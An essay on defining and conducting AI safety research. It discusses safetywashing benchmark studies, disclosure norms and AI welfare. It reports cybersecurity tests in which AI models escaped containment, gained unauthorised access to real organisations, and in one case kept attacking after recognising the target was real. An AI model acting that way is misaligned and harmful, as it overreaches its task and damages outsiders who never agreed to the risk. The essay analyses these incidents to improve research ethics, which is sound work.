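Harding and Kirk-Giannini set two tests for deciding which meaning of "AI safety" would serve us best. They do not claim to have discovered what the term really means.

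A good definition of AI safety should explain what the field's typical projects have in common. Most technical safety research is about existing systems, and its methods work equally well against large and small harms. A language model produces both hate speech and bomb-making instructions because it learned from text containing them. If AI safety were only about catastrophes, two researchers could run the same experiment and only the one who mentioned future systems would be doing safety research.

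A good definition should also help to reduce harm. Harding and Kirk-Giannini imagine three research communities. The first chooses projects and experts by how much harm they are likely to prevent. The second does the same but considers only catastrophes, and the third considers only engineering. They conclude that the first would prevent the most harm. They expect the objection that research on catastrophes would lose out in a broad field, and reply that it would lose only its automatic priority and would still get funding if it deserved it.

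The argument about what projects have in common is strong. The argument about reducing harm is weaker, because Harding and Kirk-Giannini assume a community that always backs the most useful projects, which is bound to do better than one that cannot. Real funders have to guess which projects are most useful. They can count today's victims of a biased algorithm but can only estimate the chance of a disaster that has never happened, so they may favour present harms because these are easier to document. A separate field for catastrophic risk protects that work from this comparison, which is a reasonable precaution if the risk is substantial but otherwise wastes money.

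A narrower definition of AI safety also makes it harder for companies to claim credit for safety. Companies will pay to make software more reliable whether or not anyone is worried about AI, because customers want it. If every improvement in reliability counts as safety research, a company can report rapid progress on safety when it has only made a better product. Silva put reliability in a separate category partly for this reason. Harding and Kirk-Giannini have the opposite fear, that a company will talk about distant catastrophes to avoid regulation of its current products. Companies could do either, and no definition of safety would prevent both.

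Specialists also need narrow subjects for practical reasons. A referee who can check a proof about learning agents usually can't judge interviews with people who were refused a loan. But this is an argument for specialties within a field, as in medicine, and Harding and Kirk-Giannini can accept it. They object to automatic exclusion, and recommend that the two kinds of research appear at the same venues, that companies stop keeping separate "ethics" and "safety" teams, and that safety funders consider projects that never mention catastrophe.

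### Whether a sharp boundary helps a young field

A sharp boundary with AI ethics probably helped AI safety at the start. When only 50 to 100 people worked on alignment, they needed shared questions and vocabulary more than breadth. Nanoethics, by contrast, stalled partly because it had no questions of its own.

The boundary with AI ethics may also have helped safety researchers to join machine learning. Their papers report benchmark scores and measurements of what happens inside models, which referees at machine-learning conferences know how to judge. Of the safety papers that Silva found, 97% were at machine-learning and language conferences. AI safety is therefore connected to computer science but isolated from people who study how AI affects the public. Ahmed and her colleagues found that it recruited many of its members through forums and career advisers that those people had little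 reason to use.

This kind of isolation does more harm as a field grows. A few dozen people arguing about hypothetical machines could do without evidence from patients, tenants or job applicants. Safety researchers now help to write company policies and advise governments, yet only about 1% of the papers in Silva's count involved studies of people, and fewer than 1% drew on evidence from deployed systems. Without such evidence, researchers can easily miss faults that do not appear on a benchmark.

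Researchers can be strict about their questions and standards of proof and still be open about whom they work with. Human enhancement ethicists asked narrow questions, but they published in the same bioethics journals as their opponents, who helped improve their arguments. AI safety and AI ethics researchers have fewer places to meet. One is the conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, where Roytburg and Miller presented their results. They praise the conference for bringing the fields together, but note that even its call for papers tends to put safety and ethics in separate tracks.

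## Ethical questions about how AI safety research is done

Safety researchers also face ethical questions about their own conduct. Rueda asked whether it is ethical to do human enhancement ethics. The main danger there was wasted time and money, because an article about a hypothetical pill rarely hurts anyone. AI safety researchers can do more damage, either by helping companies build the systems they worry about or by losing control of a model while testing it.

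### Safety work that speeds up capabilities

Training models on human preferences began as alignment research, but it also made chatbots good enough to sell, which drew more money into AI. Critics conclude that some safety work does more harm than good. Defenders reply that companies would soon have found the method anyway, and that companies will adopt a safety technique only if it doesn't ruin the product.

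Suppose a technique lowers the chance of a catastrophe from 10% to 9% but brings powerful AI systems forward by a year. If other researchers would have used that year to lower the chance by two percentage points, the risk is 9% instead of 8%, and the technique has done harm. If they would have lowered it by only half a point, the risk is 9% instead of 9.5%, and the technique has helped. Nobody knows how much a year of research would lower the risk, so people who agree about a technique's effects can still disagree about whether to develop it.

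### The safetywashing study

A company that has only made its model more capable may see its safety scores rise too, and advertise this as progress on safety. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) investigated which safety benchmarks, or standard tests, allow this in *Safetywashing*.

The researchers first gave each of 26 chat models a capabilities score based on its results on twelve tests of knowledge and reasoning. They calculated the score using principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of results that best separates the models. This combination accounted for about 71% of the variation in the results. They then ranked the models by capabilities score and by each safety benchmark, and compared each benchmark's ranking with the capabilities ranking using Spearman's correlation, where 100% means the order is the same and −100% means it is reversed.

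The capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. A safety benchmark that correlated with them about as strongly was therefore measuring much the same thing. Ren and colleagues counted correlations below 40% as low. The table gives some of their results, with every benchmark scored so that higher means safer.

| What the benchmark rewards | Correlation with capabilities |
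|---|---|
| Recognising everyday moral considerations (ETHICS) | 82.2% |
| Avoiding common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 81.2% |
| Giving answers that people prefer (MT-Bench) | 78.7% |
| Treating groups alike in decisions such as loans (Discrim-Eval) | 33.2% |
| Resisting another AI's attempts to get harmful answers (TAP) | −42.8% |
| Not simply repeating the user's opinion (Sycophancy) | −66.8% |
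| Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons (WMDP) | −87.5% |

About half the safety benchmarks in one study were closely tied to models' capabilities. But more capable models were also more likely to flatter users and had more knowledge that could help someone build a weapon, so capability did not make them safer overall. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) gives the example of GPT-5, which is better than GPT-2 by ordinary standards but might reasonably rank lower on a safety test, because GPT-2 cannot help anyone design a weapon.

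The choice of formula can matter as much as the subject of the test. A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy. Suppose model A gives every answer 90% confidence and is right 90% of the time, while model B gives every answer 60% confidence and is right 60% of the time. Both are perfectly calibrated. But the Brier score, a common measure on which lower is better, adds *p*(1 − *p*) to the calibration error, where *p* is the proportion of right answers. Model A scores 0.09 and model B scores 0.24, so A looks better calibrated only because it is more accurate. Among the chat models, the Brier score had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, while a measure of calibration error alone had a correlation of only 20.1%.

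Some of the correlation may have an innocent explanation, since companies that can afford bigger models may also spend more on safety training. But this is unlikely to explain most of it, because Ren and colleagues found fairly high correlations even in base models, which have not yet had that training (69.7% for TruthfulQA).

Their study shows that capability work raises many safety scores, but it doesn't show how much safety work raises capabilities. They also go too far when they call alignment theory "a counterproductive paradigm". MT-Bench measures whether people like a chatbot's answers, whereas alignment theorists worry that a far more capable system would pursue aims nobody intended. MT-Bench is therefore a poor test of that worry, and its results don't show that the worry is misguided.

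### Later tests of safety benchmarks

All those models date from 2024 or earlier. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) examined four benchmarks for AI agents, using up to 22 models released in 2024 and 2025. In one benchmark, R-Judge, a model reads records of what agents did and decides which were unsafe. The correct answer is "unsafe" for 52.7% of the records. R-Judge's main score, F1, combines the proportion of unsafe records that a model finds with the proportion of its "unsafe" answers that are correct. A program that always answered "unsafe" would find every unsafe record and be right 52.7% of the time, so its score would be 2 × 0.527 ÷ 1.527, or 0.69. Five of the 21 models tested on R-Judge scored lower.

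The correlation with capability also depended on how models were scored. F1 had a 76% correlation with a general-knowledge test, but the proportion of harmless records that models correctly recognised had a correlation of only 16%.

The benchmarks also ranked the same models differently. Of 18 models, Llama-3.1-8B had the best safety score on AgentHarm, which tests whether agents carry out harmful tasks, but it was the worst at recognising harmless records. AgentHarm's score depends on how much of a harmful task an agent completes, so an agent too incompetent to finish may look as safe as one that refuses. Wang and colleagues saw an apparent trade-off between the two skills in their first seven models (−64%), but it disappeared across all 18 (+2%). A company that quotes one safety score for a few models may therefore mislead its customers even if the figure is accurate.

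*Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a more encouraging review of research on AI agents, reports that safety training reduced agents' vulnerability substantially more than general improvements in capability would predict. At least some safety work therefore achieves something companies would not get just by building more capable models.

### When to withhold a finding

If a researcher finds a phrase that bypasses every major chatbot's safety training and publishes it, developers can fix the fault and other researchers can check her claim, but criminals can use the phrase in the meantime.

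It is risky to let individual research teams decide whether a discovery is safe to publish. Suppose five teams independently make the same discovery, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly deciding it is safe to publish. The chance that at least one publishes is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. But secrecy has dangers too, because a company can describe a result as hazardous when it is only embarrassing.

In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Keivan Navaie of Lancaster University proposes a procedure that addresses both dangers. Researchers would choose among four levels of disclosure. They could publish everything, publish with dangerous details removed, share the material only with vetted outsiders, or announce the restriction now and release the material later.

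A committee would have to approve any restriction. It would normally include the lead researcher, a safety reviewer from outside the study and an outside expert. The committee would record who might misuse the material, how likely and serious the harm would be, whether removing details would help, which level of restriction it had chosen and when it would reconsider. Its members' names and a brief explanation would go into a public log. Anyone could challenge the decision, and a second committee, with at least half its members new, would then review it.

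The log is the most useful part, because outsiders would at least learn that something was missing. The committee is less reassuring, since the lead researcher has an interest in the outcome. For less consequential claims, a company could also use its own safety staff instead of the outside expert. The procedure can't help if a company never mentions a result to anyone.

### Employers and donors

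Ren and colleagues think that company publicity and the search for grants both encourage safetywashing. Companies report safety scores that rise with capability, and researchers describe capability work as safety work because donors will fund it. For example, Google DeepMind reported improvement on one of the two question sets in a bias test as a safety result. The test's creators had included that set mainly for comparison, and scores on it had a 76.8% correlation with capabilities. Ren and colleagues did not count how often companies or researchers do this.

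The researchers had a stake in the results, since most of them worked at the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that had helped create some of the benchmarks they studied. The center's test of weapons knowledge did well in their study. But ETHICS, which their co-author Dan Hendrycks had helped create, did badly, which suggests that they were willing to criticise their own work.

The best way to find out whether employers or donors influence results would be to have independent researchers repeat the studies, but this seems to be rare. Navaie examined ten alignment papers and found none that cited an independent check of its main claim. The sample is so small that the true proportion of papers citing such a check could be as high as 28%, and Navaie was the only person who judged the papers. Nine of the ten discussed their limitations at some length.

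Under the proposed code, authors would have to name their funders and say whether a company gave them access that other researchers could not get. METR did something similar when it disclosed that OpenAI had to approve its report on GPT-5.6 Sol. Such disclosures help readers decide how far to trust a published result, but readers would still not learn about a study that a company's lawyers stopped.

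### Harm to outsiders during tests

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs, and its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three incidents in which its models gained unauthorised access to real organisations.

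The models' task was to attack fictional targets inside a simulation. They were told they had no internet access, but they did, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the firm that provided the test environments. In the most serious case, a model reached a database containing several hundred rows of real data and continued its attack after recognising the target was real. In another, a model published harmful software that ran on 15 real systems. A third model stopped when it realised its target was real. Anthropic reached two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed anything.

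The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had a similar failure that month. On 28 July its security staff noticed unusual data transfers during a test. They found that agents had taken 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs, and they contained the incident within about an hour. According to AISI's technical paper, which the programmer Willison (2026) quotes, the activity began on 25 July, the attempts failed, and AISI knows of no real harm. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that most of the behaviour came from an agent running Anthropic's Mythos 5.

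Anthropic's account mentions no ethics review before the tests, but it lists ordinary checks that might have prevented the incidents. Staff at either company could have tested every route to the internet beforehand, watched the logs during the tests, or read the records more carefully afterwards. They could also have told the models which systems were off limits. Anthropic considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. This is partly fair, because the models had false information about where they were. But the distinction makes little difference to an organisation whose data a model has taken. Anthropic was also judging itself, though it was discussing an independent review with METR.

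According to Cyber Daily, AISI deliberately gave the agents internet access and disabled some of their safety filters. Anyone reviewing the plan beforehand should have asked what would stop the agents from acting against outsiders.

There are good reasons to run such tests. A company that skips them may release a model without knowing what it can do, and a realistic test may reveal abilities that a sealed one misses. But the organisations whose systems the models entered had not agreed to take part. Unlike participants in medical research, they had no chance to refuse a risk taken for the benefit of others, so the people running the tests had a stronger duty to protect them.

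Anthropic promised to release one transcript with light redactions. It held back the others for the time being to protect the organisations affected, but was discussing full access for METR. This approach resembles the middle levels of Navaie's scheme, though Anthropic's account does not mention an independent committee.

### What researchers might owe the systems they test

The people these tests put at risk clearly matter morally, but it is much less certain that AI systems do. A system would have welfare if, for example, it could suffer, but nobody can reliably tell whether one can.

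Robert Long, Jeff Sebo and Toni Sims (2025), in *Is there a tension between AI safety and AI welfare?*, argue that the two aims are in moderately strong tension. They point out that many safety measures would raise serious moral questions if used on people. Researchers put a model into a false scenario to see whether it will scheme, read its private reasoning, retrain it if they dislike the result, and eventually delete it, which would count as deception, surveillance, alteration and killing if the subject were human.

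Long, Sebo and Sims want researchers to look for measures that serve both aims and to plan how to handle the conflicts that remain. They do not conclude that safety research should stop.

Sceptics can reply that present systems probably have no welfare, so any sacrifice for their sake would be wasted. A model's complaints are poor evidence that it has welfare, because it learned to write from people who complain. But a small chance that a system can suffer may still justify inexpensive precautions, such as storing a model instead of deleting it. The case for them is stronger when researchers run the same experiment thousands of times.

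The objection is stronger when protecting a system would put people in danger. If researchers stopped monitoring a model to respect its privacy, they might miss signs that it was about to harm someone. That risk would be hard to justify for the sake of a system that may feel nothing.

Honesty towards AI models does not always conflict with safety. In Anthropic's tests, the models attacked real organisations partly because someone had mistakenly told them they were in a simulation. Accurate instructions might have protected those organisations, whether or not anyone owed the models honesty.

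### The proposed code of norms

Navaie's code has eight principles, and its requirements increase when more depends on researchers' claims. Its four tiers range from exploratory ideas to claims that companies or governments use to justify releasing a system. If a university team retrained a chatbot and claimed that its method makes dangerous deception less likely, that claim would belong in the third tier. The table shows what the team would have to do, assuming each tier adds to the requirements of the one below.

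| Principle | What the team would do | Needed in the third tier? |
|---|---|---|
| Radical transparency | Register its hypotheses or analysis plan in advance, then release its materials or explain what it is withholding | Yes |
| Comprehensive integrity | Report failed experiments and name its funders | Yes |
| Evidence-proportional claims | Claim only the reduction it measured, in the kinds of conversation it tested | Yes |
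| Reproducibility and adversarial verification | Have a separate team repeat the study or try to refute it | Yes |
| Stewardship of research materials | Keep permanent, numbered versions that others can find and reuse | No |
| Institutionalised scepticism | Publish the results of organised attempts to make the new chatbot deceive people | Yes |
| Reflexive uncertainty accounting | Keep an up-to-date list of its assumptions and of what might prove it wrong | Yes |
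| Epistemic hygiene | Label speculation and ask someone to argue against the conclusion | Only the labelling |

The independent check would probably be the greatest burden. A small team might wait months for another group to repeat its work, and might have to pay for the computing. Navaie acknowledges that the code could favour rich laboratories and suggests grants and computing credits for the others.

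Navaie tried out the code on eight well-known papers, scoring each from 0 to 2 on every principle. All eight scored 0 for full reporting and for uncertainty accounting. Navaie describes the scores for independent verification as also near zero, but the accompanying table gives an average of about 0.6. A second person scored only three of the papers, and 83% of those scores matched Navaie's.

The code also needs revision before anyone could enforce it. The eighth principle is at first epistemic hygiene, but in the scoring guide it is "decision relevance", which requires authors to explain what decisions their results can support. Researchers could also avoid the stricter rules by describing a claim as less important than it is. To address this, Navaie proposes a lottery to select some claims for independent checks. But only claims in the top two tiers would enter the lottery, so a team could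 avoid it by putting its claim in a lower tier.

A laboratory that adopted the code alone would bear costs that its competitors avoided. Navaie therefore looks to institutions that can impose the same rules on everyone:

- Journals and conferences could reject papers that do not comply.
- Funders could set aside 5–10% of their safety budgets for people who try to refute important claims. For the £27 million Alignment Project, that would be between £1.35 million and £2.7 million.
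- Regulators could write similar requirements into codes of practice, and governments could demand compliance from companies that sell to them.

Journals have the least influence over the most important claims, those that a model is safe to release, because a company can announce them on its own website. Funders have little influence over a company that pays for its own research. Only regulators and large customers could put much pressure on companies over these claims.

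The code appeared in July 2026, and Navaie names no journal, funder or laboratory that has adopted it. Navaie calls it a well-specified proposal, not a proven remedy, and plans to test it in four stages, the last of which is a trial with a willing institution.

### Voluntary codes and review boards required by law

In bioethics, by contrast, the National Research Act of 1974 made review boards compulsory. These boards are guided by the Belmont Report's principles and can stop a study before it begins.

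Navaie's code mostly applies when researchers publish, and it protects readers from weak evidence more than bystanders from harm. A company could follow all eight of its principles without checking whether its test machines could reach the internet. The code's disclosure committee resembles a review board, but it decides what researchers may withhold, not whether they should run an experiment.

A law copied from the 1974 Act would probably not have covered the summer's incidents either. The Act covered people who took part in federally funded research, but Anthropic was testing its own products, and nobody at the three organisations was a research participant. AISI is part of the British government, which could require reviews of its tests without passing a law that covers companies.

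Compulsory review would also have drawbacks. Companies test models shortly before releasing them, and if a board took months to approve the tests, they might test less, which would also put people at risk. A company can change its own rules much faster. Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests on the day it found the first suspicious transcripts. But under voluntary rules, the company itself decides when the tests are safe enough to restart.

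A narrower law could avoid much of the delay by requiring independent approval only for tests in which a model might affect outsiders. It could exempt the many studies that involve reading a model's internal workings or scoring its answers. The reviewers would need to include computer-security experts to judge whether the barriers around the model would hold, and people with other training to judge whether the remaining risk was fair to those who had not agreed to it.

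The American boards were created only after a scandal in which the treatment of known victims shocked the public. Legislators may feel less pressure over the organisations that Anthropic's models entered, since the two that Anthropic reached did not know anything had happened until the company told them.
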